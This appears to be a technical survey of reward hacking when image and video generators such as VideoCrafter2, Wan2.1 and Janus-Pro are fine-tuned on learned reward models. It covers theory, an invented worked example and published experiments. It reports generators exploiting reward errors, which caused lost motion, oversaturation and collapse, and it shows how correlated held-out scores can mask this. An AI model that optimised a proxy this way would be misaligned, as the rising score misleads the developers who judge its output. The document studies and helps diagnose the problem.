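| λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean R | Mean Q | Covariance of R and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.015 |
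| 1 | 40% | 48% | 12% | 0.83 | 0.24 | −0.430 |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 58% | 2.06 | −0.84 | −1.429 |

Before training, the covariance is positive because good videos are thirty times as common as exploits. Light optimisation mainly replaces ordinary videos with good ones, so quality rises. But each increase in λ multiplies exploits by a larger factor than good videos. Quality peaks near λ = 0.53, drops below its starting value near λ = 0.9, and ends far lower, while the reward rises throughout. This curve is invented, but training runs on Stable Diffusion provide measured curves for comparison.

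A developer could examine the base model and easily miss the problem, because a sample of 100 videos has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. The covariance would then come out at about 0.21 instead of the true 0.148, and the developer would forecast that quality keeps rising towards 1.

### A correlation that holds only for the base model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. For a generator, that behaviour is the base model's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with the best possible policy for it.

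In the invented example, the correlation between the reward R and quality Q is 0.54, so R is a correlated proxy. It is also hackable, because the generator with the highest possible R produces only exploits. Under this definition, a fall in quality counts as hacking only if quality drops below the base model's. Between λ = 0.53 and λ = 0.9, quality falls as the reward rises but stays above the base model's, so a human comparison with the base model would not reveal that training had gone past its best point.

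Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward. For a generator that makes one output per prompt, it becomes

ΔQ / σ_Q ≥ (1/ρ) · [ΔR / σ_R − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

ΔQ and ΔR are the changes in the means of Q and R from the base model. The standard deviations σ_Q and σ_R and the correlation ρ are those of the base model's outputs. χ² measures how far the new distribution p is from the base model's distribution p₀, and equals the sum of p(x)²/p₀(x) over all outputs x, minus one.

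The bound follows from splitting R into ρ times Q and an error, with R and Q both measured in standard deviations. The error is uncorrelated with Q and has variance 1 − ρ². A shift of size χ² in the distribution can raise the average error by at most the square root in the bound. If R rises by more than that, the rest of the gain must come from Q.

In the invented example, the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.039 at λ = 0.5, and the actual gain is 0.049. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.039 at λ = 1 (the actual loss is 0.038) and up to 1.47 at λ = 2 (the actual loss is 1.12). So the theorem guarantees an improvement from light optimisation, but not at the two higher values of λ.

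The theorem holds only if the base model could also make everything the new generator makes. Applying it also requires ρ, which nobody knows exactly because true quality is unobserved. A developer would have to estimate ρ from human judgements of the base model's outputs, where exploits are rarest.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the result to argue for penalising χ² instead of the KL divergence. The KL divergence grows linearly with the logarithm of p/p₀, while χ² grows exponentially with it, so a χ² penalty increases far more when a rare output becomes common. In the example, raising λ from 1 to 2 increases the KL divergence from 0.30 to 2.19 and χ² from 1.4 to 33. A generator can therefore exploit the reward model while incurring only a moderate KL penalty.

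They tested the definition and the penalty on a small grid world and four larger tasks. One was a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Under ordinary driving, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained on speed alone blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

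The team also fine-tuned a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty to 16.94. These gains are optimistic because the team selected the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer can't do in practice. The larger reward model was also an imperfect stand-in, since the team found that a language model could hack it too with enough optimisation.

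A proxy reward can closely match the true reward and still lead to a poor policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a very valuable final one. If the proxy adds even a small reward for the intermediate goal, staying there forever can become the best policy under the proxy. A video generator can't fail in exactly this way, because it receives its reward only after the last denoising step. But a small error in its reward can still cause a large loss in quality if optimisation concentrates on that error.

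### Properties left out of the reward

Quality can also fall without an exploit, when a reward correctly measures everything it covers but leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each, but a constraint limits how much of all of them is possible together. The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

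The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" states that if a proxy leaves out some attributes and optimising it settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would improve the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

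Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and utility rises to 20. Revenue and engagement then rise to about 7.07 each, while diversity and well-being fall to 0 and utility falls to 14.1. This happens even though the proxy measures revenue and engagement accurately.

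An average of frame scores doesn't measure motion, and any score for single videos doesn't measure the variety between them. The losses of motion and variety on VideoCrafter2 are at least consistent with the model, but it is less certain that the model's assumptions hold for a generator. The argument requires that giving up motion makes better frames possible. This is plausible, since limbs can blur and poses can look awkward in mid-movement. But a base generator may be well short of the best it could do, in which case training could improve frames and motion together.

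A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. The conditions include that an omitted attribute can fall very low, and that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. This result applies less well to video because motion can't fall below zero, so losing motion can do no more harm than making the clip completely still.

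Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small steps in optimising a proxy can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility from increasing it slightly, divided by the resources this takes. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and the optimiser wastes no resources, every gain in the proxy near the starting state also raises utility. As these attributes increase, their sensitivities can fall below those of the omitted ones. An image reward may therefore help a generator whose frames are poor, but stop helping once the frames are good and the lack of motion matters more.

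### Why PickScore and HPSv2 agree

Two reward models' scores can rise and fall together because both models detect real quality. PickScore, which learned from the choices of web users, predicts 79.8% of the choices in HPSv2's test set, according to Wu and colleagues. HPSv2 itself reaches 83.3%, helped by its developers tuning its training settings for accuracy on this test set. Two individual annotators agree 78.1% of the time. Different people judged different images for the two models' datasets, so much of the agreement between PickScore and HPSv2's annotators must come from shared preferences.

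Kirstain and colleagues also used PickScore to select images. They generated several images for each prompt, varying the noise and adding phrases about quality to the prompt, and kept the one with the highest score. Human raters preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons. Choosing the best of several candidates is a mild form of optimisation, comparable to a small λ, so the result supports the rising part of the curve.

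The agreement is much weaker between images of similar quality. HPSv2's test set includes images from nine generators, some far better than others. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced another reward model, with a test set that contains only Stable Diffusion images. On that set, PickScore's accuracy drops to 62.9% and HPSv2's to 65.7%, about the same as the 65.3% agreement between two people. During fine-tuning, all outputs for a prompt come from one generator, so the covariance due to real quality may be smaller than accuracy on mixed test sets suggests.

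The two models also started from the same size of CLIP network, as the VADER code indicated. Kirstain and colleagues call it CLIP-H, and Wu and colleagues used a version the OpenCLIP project pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. Both teams fine-tuned for 4,000 steps in batches of 128 examples, at learning rates of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. Wu and colleagues did not change the first 12 of the 32 image layers or the first 13 of the 24 text layers.

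Pretraining contributes a lot to a preference model's accuracy, but it isn't enough on its own. CLIP-H without fine-tuning predicts 60.8% of the choices in PickScore's test set, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore. But when Wu and colleagues froze HPSv2's whole image encoder, the model still reached 78.4% on its own test set. Most of its accuracy is therefore available from image features learned before any training on preference data, so weaknesses inherited from pretraining could matter a great deal.

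HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on similar kinds of data, though their prompts come from different sources. About three quarters of HPSv2's training prompts come from the public log DiffusionDB. ImageReward also takes its prompts from DiffusionDB, so it is more closely connected to HPSv2 than PickScore is. Two versions of Stable Diffusion made about half of HPSv2's images, and nearly all the rest came from DALL·E 2, CogView2 and real photographs. PickScore's images all come from other versions of Stable Diffusion, so both HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on images with many of Stable Diffusion's typical faults.

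The people who made the choices also seem to have favoured looks over prompt match. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to rank an attractive image above a badly distorted or blurred one, even if the distorted image fits the prompt better. In their example for a prompt asking for a cat with two horns, a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurred one with structural defects. Kirstain and colleagues observed that PickScore often selects a more pleasing image than plain CLIP does, sometimes one that matches the prompt less well. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, correctly predicts 76.8% of the choices in HPSv2's test set. Training on either score could therefore raise the other by making images prettier, without improving prompt match.

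Scores may also move together because the reward models favour saturated colour, but the evidence is indirect. Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3. The guidance scale controls how strongly the sampler pushes an image towards the prompt, and high values tend to intensify colour and contrast. They also change composition and detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate colour. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list high-contrast image artefacts among the superficial traits that can raise a reward without improving the result.

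### Held-out scores with the same errors

Common origins make a rising held-out score harder to interpret. Suppose that the training reward is R = q + c + e and the held-out score is S = q + c + f. Here q is real quality, c an error that both models make, and e and f are errors of their own. If all four parts vary independently, then

Cov(R, S) = Var(q) + Var(c), while Cov(R, q) = Var(q).

The separate errors e and f drop out, so a gain in S shows that training has done more than exploit errors specific to R. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from quality, q, and how much from the shared error, c. If q and c vary equally, only half of the initial rise in S reflects better quality. That proportion can shrink with stronger optimisation, because extreme values of c may be easier to produce than extreme values of q.

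Adding two held-out scores, S and T, to the invented example shows the difference. S gives ordinary videos 0 points, good ones 1 and exploits 2, so it partly shares R's error. T gives them 0, 1 and 0 points, so it doesn't reward exploits, but it doesn't penalize them relative to ordinary videos either.

| λ | Mean R | Mean S | Mean T | True quality Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
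| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 1.48 | 0.32 | −0.84 |

S rises throughout, so it does not reflect the loss of quality. T rises and then falls, but at λ = 2 it is still slightly above its starting value, even though quality has collapsed. Someone who compared only the base model with the final generator would conclude from T that training had helped a little. Scoring the generator at several points during training would show T's decline.

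Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of common origins on language models. They pretrained five copies of the T5 network at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

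One reward model was then used to choose the best of 64 summaries, and the others scored its choice. By the choosing model's own score, that summary was 2.21 points better than a random one. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by those from other runs, a difference of about 17%. The same-run models may overestimate the gain by more than that, since the models from other runs had the same architecture and preference data and could share errors of their own.

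The preference data also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on the rewards, then compared two judges. One was a larger T5 trained on the same preference data. The other was PaLM-2, a general language model that had not seen this data and was prompted to pick the better answer. PaLM-2's judgements showed more reward hacking, with its preference for the trained model declining as training moved the model further from its starting point. Neither judge is a person, but the comparison suggests that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward can overrate the trained model.

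Averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all five members of an ensemble made, even though each came from a different pretraining run. When they trained a dialogue assistant on the average score, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Preferred answers in that data contained lists no more often than rejected ones. A summariser trained in the same way doubled the length of its summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the training data, so their agreement there doesn't show that they are accurate. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later studies with similar findings. In one of them, ensembles whose members had separate LoRA updates resisted reward hacking better than ensembles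 whose members differed only in their last linear layer.

PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on separate preference data but started from very similar networks. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with that combination. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in two, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a language model and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think even this gap may understate the reward hacking, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. By the same reasoning, HPSv2 gains after PickScore training are some evidence of better frames, but the same gains would be stronger evidence if they came from a judge that had a different network, was trained on different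 data and scored the whole clip.

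## Wan2.1 trained on a frozen reward model that reads latents

PickScore and HPSv2 score one frame at a time, so a generator trained on them can lose motion without losing reward. The same can happen with a reward model that receives the whole clip. In September 2026, researchers from Cornell, Hong Kong and Johns Hopkins published CoRe, in which Wan2.1 lost more than half of its motion while training on such a model. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an openly available rectified flow model for video.

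### What a latent reward model is

A latent reward model scores a video from its compressed latent, without using the decoded frames. The one in CoRe pools intermediate features from a video generator into a single vector, which a small network called the reward head turns into a score between 0 and 1. CoRe trained the model on VideoDPO, a dataset of preferred and rejected videos.

Video generators are a natural starting point for a reward model that reads latents because they already process noisy latents at every stage of denoising. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) used the same idea for images. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) developed the video method that CoRe builds on. That paper's reward model judged motion quality correctly for 84% of test videos, compared with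 79% for VideoAlign's motion score, but it had the advantage of training on videos from the same source as the test set.

The main attraction is cost. A latent reward model removes the decoder from VADER's gradient chain, so the gradient passes straight from the score to the latent z and then to the weights θ:

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

A video decoder may expand each latent position into a block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames. According to *Euphonium* (2026), passing a gradient back through the decoder for a whole clip exceeds the memory of typical training GPUs. Mi and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried this with all 81 frames of a Wan2.1 video. With a latent reward, they could train on all 81 frames, using 67 GB and 51 seconds per step. A pixel reward applied to only the first frame took 55 GB and 72 seconds per step.

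A model that reads latents can also learn to predict an existing reward model's scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that can replace image or video rewards. *VELR* does this for large video reward models and reports using as little as 12.4% of the memory that standard reward-gradient training needs.

The short gradient path also makes the reward easier to exploit. With a pixel reward, a change in the latent affects the score only by changing the picture. A latent reward model scores the latent directly, so it can respond to changes that the decoder turns into blur or barely shows, and its gradient gives the generator a direct way to make those changes. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about its latent reward model for images. Held-out PickScore rose together with the paper's reward over 150 training steps, but longer training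 inserted unrequested objects and made the style drift. The paper suggests adding a check on the pixels, because a latent model may give too little weight to visible artefacts.

### The fixed reward with and without a data anchor

The CoRe team first kept the reward model frozen and restrained the generator with a data anchor: while training on the reward, the generator also kept learning to predict the velocity for videos from the dataset, as in pretraining. A KL penalty instead compares the generator with the base model.

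| Measure | Base model | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.636 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 64.23 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 97.59 |

The dynamic degree scores correspond to 49 moving videos out of 72 before training and 20 after it. That fall is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to which videos were sampled. It is also larger than the 30% fall on VideoCrafter2 after PickScore training. The covariance identity would predict such a fall if the reward model tended to score still videos higher than moving ones for the same prompt.

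The rise in subject consistency looks like an improvement, but the loss of motion can produce it. VBench represents the subject in frame t by a feature vector d_t of length one, and computes

S = average over t ≥ 2 of ½ · (⟨d₁, d_t⟩ + ⟨d_{t−1}, d_t⟩).

The subject consistency formula compares each frame with the first frame and the previous one, so a still video gets the maximum score of 1. The trade-off between motion and consistency also exists among generators not fine-tuned on a reward. Huang and colleagues originally tested four, and their order by dynamic degree is the reverse of their order by subject consistency. For example, VideoCrafter scored 89.7 for dynamic degree and 86.2 for subject consistency, while CogVideo scored 42.2 and 92.2.

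Without the data anchor, the generator failed much faster. The reward reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates, after the videos had blurred at about step 15. Grid-like artefacts appeared by step 24, and the videos had collapsed by step 100. The speed fits the argument about the short gradient path, but a direct test would need to compare the same reward with and without a decoder.

The anchor therefore slowed the damage but also limited the gain in reward. Another plot from the study shows no clear upward trend in the anchored reward over 2,500 updates, which makes the rise from 0.636 to 0.742 less certain. The team concludes that a frozen reward leads either to rapid exploitation or to little effective optimisation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related result for image generators, where runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar reward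 hacking once they reached similar rewards.

The table that compares reward settings and the table for the 1,000-step run give different values for the fixed reward at step 500. In the comparison table, imaging quality falls to 60.01, while dynamic degree stays at the base model's level. The appendix does not explain the difference. It describes the generator in the comparison only as the pipeline with a frozen latent reward model and lists no separate settings for it. The values may come from separate training runs or from different ways of averaging the weights before evaluation. Either way, it is uncertain which kind of damage the fixed reward causes. The 1,000-step run mostly lost motion and the comparison run mostly lost sharpness, so a developer who checked only one of these properties could miss the problem.

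In the comparison run, two scores that both rate single frames also moved in opposite directions. Aesthetic quality rose from 60.3 to 64.2, while imaging quality fell by about eight points. Frames can apparently score higher on the LAION predictor while becoming blurrier or noisier.

### How the outputs left the reward model's training data

The team calls the cause distributional escape. Within a few hundred updates, the generator's outputs move beyond the best-scoring training videos, into a region where the reward model's scores were never corrected. The features that distinguished good videos from bad ones still raise the score there, whether or not the videos improve.

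At step 500, the reward model gave generated videos a mean score of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for the reference videos from the dataset, which the team calls "real". The generated videos scored higher even though they had become worse.

The team also plotted the features that enter the reward head. Dataset videos spread across the full range of scores, while generated videos formed a separate cluster beyond the high-scoring end. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours came from the other group, compared with about 50% for two equally large, well-mixed groups. Some separation may have existed before reward training, since a generator's output never matches a dataset perfectly. The score gap is better evidence of escape because it grew during training.

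Reward models can lose accuracy on videos from an unfamiliar generator. Mi and colleagues trained one reward model on Wan2.1 videos and another on videos from Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo, then tested both on new videos from Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo. The model trained on Wan2.1 videos was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the other model. None of the test videos came from a generator trained to exploit the reward model, so accuracy could fall much further during reward training.

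A reward model's high accuracy on held-out data is not enough to prevent reward hacking. CoRe built reward models from four blocks (groups of layers) of the video network and counted the generator updates before dynamic degree fell below 30.

| Source of features | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Correlation with imaging quality | Updates before motion collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 4 | 68.2% | 0.41 | 420 |
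| Block 8 | 76.4% | 0.54 | 850 |
| Block 12 | 74.1% | 0.43 | 510 |
| Block 16 | 71.6% | 0.37 | 290 |

The reward model built on block 16 was more accurate on held-out preferences than the one built on block 4, but motion collapsed sooner when Wan2.1 was trained on it. Across the four reward models, the order in which motion collapsed follows the correlation between the reward and imaging quality on generated videos. Two unrelated rankings of four models would agree this well about 4% of the time. The pattern still makes sense, because the reward model judges generated videos during training, and the videos in the held-out preference data may not resemble them.

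### A frozen latent reward that increased motion

Mi and colleagues found the opposite effect on motion with a frozen reward model that reads latents. They trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 using a reward model that had learned from professional annotators' judgements of motion in generated portrait videos. The annotators labelled the videos for physical plausibility and for deformed bodies or objects. They alternated between training Wan2.1 to raise the reward and supervised training on real portrait videos.

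| Training at 480p | Dynamic degree, own test set | Dynamic degree, VBench prompts | Subject consistency, VBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.00 | 68.06 | 92.74 |
| Supervised training only | 44.00 | 62.50 | 93.21 |
| PickScore on the first frame, plus supervised training | 38.00 | 62.50 | 90.60 |
| Latent reward, plus supervised training | 68.00 | 76.39 | 94.16 |

Motion roughly tripled on the team's own 100 test inputs. Supervised training accounts for about half of that gain, presumably because the real videos contained plenty of movement. On VBench prompts, the gain at 480p was only six videos out of 72, which could be chance, but at 720p dynamic degree rose from 61.1 to 84.7. Subject consistency also rose, so the extra motion did not make subjects less stable by this measure.

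The PickScore result weakly extends the evidence from VideoCrafter2 to a newer model. Dynamic degree on VBench prompts fell by four videos, the same drop as with supervised training alone, so there is no sign that PickScore caused it. The reward covered only the first frame, and the team did not report HPS, so this experiment cannot confirm that PickScore training raises HPS on Wan2.1.

Thirty participants also made 2,250 comparisons of videos from 25 prompts. They preferred the latent-reward generator to generators trained in each of three other ways: supervised training, first-frame PickScore training, and supervised training weighted by VideoAlign's motion score. This is stronger evidence than a rise in dynamic degree, but the participants did not compare the generator with the base model.

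A frozen latent reward therefore doesn't always remove motion. The CoRe experiments used a smaller generator, general preference pairs and different anchor videos, and any of these could explain the opposite result. The number of updates is a less likely explanation, because one pass through Mi and colleagues' roughly 23,500 training samples, at 30 per batch, takes around 780 updates, which is fairly close to CoRe's 1,000.

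### Refitting the reward model during training

CoRe's remedy is to keep training the reward model as the generator changes. It repeatedly refits the reward head with a three-way preference loss on the dataset's preferred videos, its rejected videos, and the generator's current outputs. The dataset pairs preserve what the reward model learned about preferences, while the current outputs correct it on the kinds of videos the generator has just begun to produce.

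Refitting alone did not work. In the first experiments, the generator had to reach a fixed target score, and nothing else kept its videos close to those in the dataset.

| Generator | Step | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 68.1 | 96.4 | 60.3 | 67.9 |
| Lower learning rate | 300 | 89.6 | 95.6 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| | 400 | 77.8 | 96.6 | 61.9 | 65.6 |
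| | 750 | 19.4 | 97.8 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| Higher learning rate | 350 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| | 400 | 70.8 | 96.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| | 450 | 16.7 | 97.1 | 63.6 | 57.6 |

Motion first rose well above the base model's level and then collapsed. With the higher learning rate, dynamic degree fell from 83.7 to 16.7 in 100 steps. Subject consistency and aesthetic quality rose during the collapse, so training would have looked successful to anyone tracking only those scores. Testing a single early checkpoint would also have been misleading, because motion was still above the base model's level. Evaluating a running average of the generator's weights, a common way to smooth training, delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

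The team traced part of the problem to the fixed target. The refitted reward head gave both generated and dataset videos scores near 0.55, but the target was 0.9. The generator could never reach it, so the reward loss kept pushing the generator at every step. The team replaced the fixed target with a relative one, under which a generated video needs to score only as high as the dataset video for the same prompt. When it does, the reward loss is zero and no longer pushes the generator. This happened on 44% of the generator's steps, and the average reward loss fell from 0.33 to 0.04.

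A second restraint, the kernel anchor, pulls the reward-model features of each generated video towards those of the dataset video for the same prompt, so the generator can learn that video's camera and object movement. The table compares the final method's published scores with those from the appendix experiments. The average covers six VBench quality dimensions, including background consistency and motion smoothness.

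| Generator | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Aesthetic quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 60.3 | 81.4 |
| Relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 | 59.2 | 80.8 |
| Relative target and stronger kernel anchor | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 | 59.4 | 81.0 |
| Relative target and weaker kernel anchor | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 58.7 | 81.4 |
| CoRe, published result | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 | 64.47 | 84.05 |

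The relative target kept motion at the base model's level, and the kernel anchor added 12 to 15 points. In the published result, CoRe has the most motion and the highest aesthetic quality of these generators, but its imaging quality and subject consistency are below the base model's. Its overall average is higher only because of dynamic degree. The average of the other five dimensions falls from 84.0 to 83.5.

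The published result is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, which is supposed to list every run. Neither of the appendix's two generators with a kernel anchor reaches the published scores, and their averages are no better than the base model's. The published dynamic degree of 86.72 is also impossible with 72 videos, since 62 moving videos give 86.11 and 63 give 87.50. The published generator may have had a different evaluation set or different training settings. The appendix supports the claim that CoRe prevents the loss of motion more strongly than the claim that it improves overall quality.

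The team attributes the lower subject consistency to larger movements. In the appendix experiments, consistency stayed at 0.98 for still videos and fell from 0.95 to 0.90 for moving ones, while the number of moving videos rose from 50 to about 60. The extra moving videos account for less than a tenth of the overall fall. The rest comes from moving videos whose frames resemble each other less. Larger movements would lower the resemblance, but so would a face or an animal that changes shape, and one can't tell from these scores which happened. Imaging quality also fell among the still videos, from 70.4 to 66.2, so added motion can't explain all of that loss. The team suspects the generator was imitating the look of its 480p training videos.

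On the full VBench benchmark, CoRe raised the total score from 83.96 to 84.92 and the semantic score from 80.10 to 82.20, with gains in placing several objects and arranging them as prompted. On VBench-2.0, controllability rose from 33.8 to 38.3 and physics from 60.0 to 61.0. Neither benchmark was part of the training reward, so these gains are evidence that refitting did more than preserve motion. However, the evaluation relied on automatic scores, and the experiments covered only the smallest Wan2.1 model. Training took about two hours on four H100 GPUs, so it would be fairly easy to repeat the experiment with human raters and several random seeds.

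Reward models that change during training have had similar results in music and image generation. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated music from real music, and rewards output that the discriminator classifies as real. The changing reward destabilised training, so the team had to adapt the discriminator's updates to the generator's progress. For images, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained PickScore reward won 70% of image-quality comparisons against ordinary GRPO training. Optimising PickScore still tended to reduce image quality, so adversarial training had not removed all of the reward model's bias.

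## Janus-Pro trained on preference, detection and alignment rewards

In the Wan2.1 experiments, how a developer judged a training run could depend on which scores they recorded. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles tracked a wider set of eight existing scores while training the image generator Janus-Pro on four different rewards.

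An image study can't measure motion, but it is relevant to video because developers still train video generators on image rewards, as VADER did. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a video generator trained on a reward that includes the average HPSv3 score across all frames. HPSv3 is a successor to HPSv2. Exploiting HPSv3 made the videos static, so the team used a motion reward to counteract this. If an image reward gives higher scores to pictures with a certain fault, averaging it across frames rewards that fault throughout the clip.

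### The generator and its rewards

Janus-Pro is an autoregressive generator, so it doesn't work by removing noise. It represents an image as a grid of M tokens, one for each patch of the picture, and samples them one after another. The probability of an image x for the prompt c is therefore a product:

p(x | c) = p(t₁ | c) · p(t₂ | t₁, c) · … · p(t_M | t₁, …, t_{M−1}, c)

The network already outputs each factor as a probability, so policy-gradient training can use the factors directly, without the added noise that a flow model needs. The covariance identity depends only on the distribution of finished outputs, so it applies to Janus-Pro as well as to diffusion models.

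The team trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for three passes through the prompts, or about 3,000 steps. The 6,786 prompts came from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that trained the 7B version. Many specify objects and their colours, shapes or positions.

The first reward was HPSv2, which the team calls HPS. The second came from Grounding DINO, a network that finds named objects in a picture. Jiang and colleagues turn its detections into a reward in three ways, depending on the prompt. If the prompt states a number of objects, the reward is the share of object types that appear in the right number. If it states a position, the reward is

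0.6 · (position score) + 0.4 · (share of objects found),

where the position score is 1 for a correct arrangement and 0 for the wrong direction. For all other prompts, the reward is simply the share of objects found. A badly drawn dog earns as much as a well-drawn one, provided that the detector recognises it.

The third reward, ORM (output reward model), is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches the whole prompt. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". The fourth reward combines HPS with the detector.

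### How the scores moved

Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or on ORM steadily raised the training reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, which predicts technical image quality. The two sizes of Janus-Pro showed similar patterns.

The covariance identity suggests a reason. A detector identifies a cup more easily against a plain background, while HPS seems to be higher for rich, colourful scenes. If the two scores are negatively correlated among images for the same prompt, training on one lowers the other, even though people would like an image to satisfy both.

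Three other scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. VQAScore uses a model's answer to a question about the image to measure prompt match, and UnifiedReward rates quality and prompt match together. The PickScore result is surprising because on VideoCrafter2 PickScore rose when HPS was part of the training reward. HPS and PickScore have similar origins and give high scores to similar images, so a rise in HPS without a rise in PickScore suggests that much of the gain came from features that only HPS rewards. However, the two experiments used different generators, prompts and training methods, and the VideoCrafter2 reward also included the aesthetic score.

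Hong and colleagues published these results as curves without error bars. Each curve covers one category of prompt, such as colour or spatial relations, and the category changes from score to score, so it is hard to tell how far the pattern holds across all prompts. The curves for HPS training stop at step 1,200 because the measured values began to collapse soon afterwards. If the HPS score also collapsed, the later part of that run was failed training rather than reward hacking.

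*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a clearer case of reward hacking in FLUX.1-dev, a flow-based image generator. During training on HPSv2, the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated and collapsed at around step 160. Over-saturation under HPSv2 is therefore not limited to Janus-Pro.

The fall in prompt match is less general. Jiang and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro-7B on HPS alone, and its scores mostly rose on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts that combine several objects and attributes. The colour score rose from 0.636 to 0.813, the score for complex prompts from 0.356 to 0.390, and the score for spatial relations from 0.206 to 0.238. Their generator writes a short description of the planned image before drawing it, and training improves this description too, which may partly explain why prompt match improved here.

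The opposite trade-off appeared when eight graduate students ranked images from four of Jiang and colleagues' trained generators by visual appeal alone. The generator trained only on a model that checks for the objects and attributes in the prompt had the highest score of all the trained generators on complex prompts. But its average in the students' rankings was 0.22, on a scale from 0 (always last) to 3 (always first).

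### Saturated colours, plain scenes and extra limbs

A poster by Hong and colleagues reports that HPS training led to vivid colours, dramatic lighting and busy backgrounds, often with oversaturation and misplaced objects. Detector and ORM training led to simple scenes built around the requested objects, but the pictures were less varied, flatter and less realistic. Combining HPS with the detector didn't remove the excessive colour, because the training still favoured HPS.

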